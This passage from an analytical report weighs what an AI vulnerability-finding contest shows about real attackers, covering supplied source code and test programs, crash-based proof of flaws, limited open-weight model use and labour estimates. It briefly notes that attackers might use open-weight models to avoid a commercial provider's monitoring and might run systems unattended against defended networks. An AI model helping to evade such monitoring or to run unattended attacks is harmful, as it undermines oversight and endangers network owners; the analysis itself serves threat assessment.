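But the contest made other things much easier than they would be for an attacker. The organisers supplied the source code, instructions for building each program, and ready-made test programs for every scored challenge. They left five challenges that lacked test programs out of the scoring. The systems also had a standard format and three rehearsals under similar conditions. To prove a flaw existed, they only had to make a program crash, which is much easier than using the flaw to take control of someone's computer.

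Some of that preparation is getting easier. FuzzingBrain's *LLM-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patching* reports that test programs written by AI have since found flaws in all 26 targeted projects. But those projects were open source, so anyone can copy them and test them as often as they like. An attacker facing a company's private network may have no source code, no copy to rehearse on and no clear signal that a step has worked, and the defenders can respond.

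The contest is also weak evidence about open-weight models. Two teams trained their own versions of these models, but only Team Atlanta used one in the final, where it helped select code for the patching agents. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training being more costly and uncertain than prompting the best commercial models. An attacker who wanted to avoid a commercial provider's monitoring would have to give up that easier option.

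An attacker could therefore need more or less labour than the 160 person-months that 42-b3yond-6ug put in. A skilled group would probably need far less if it used published code, watched its system closely and attacked software it could study at leisure. A group that wants to leave a system running unattended against defended networks could need more, because the finalists never faced an opponent and most of their systems still broke down or malfunctioned.
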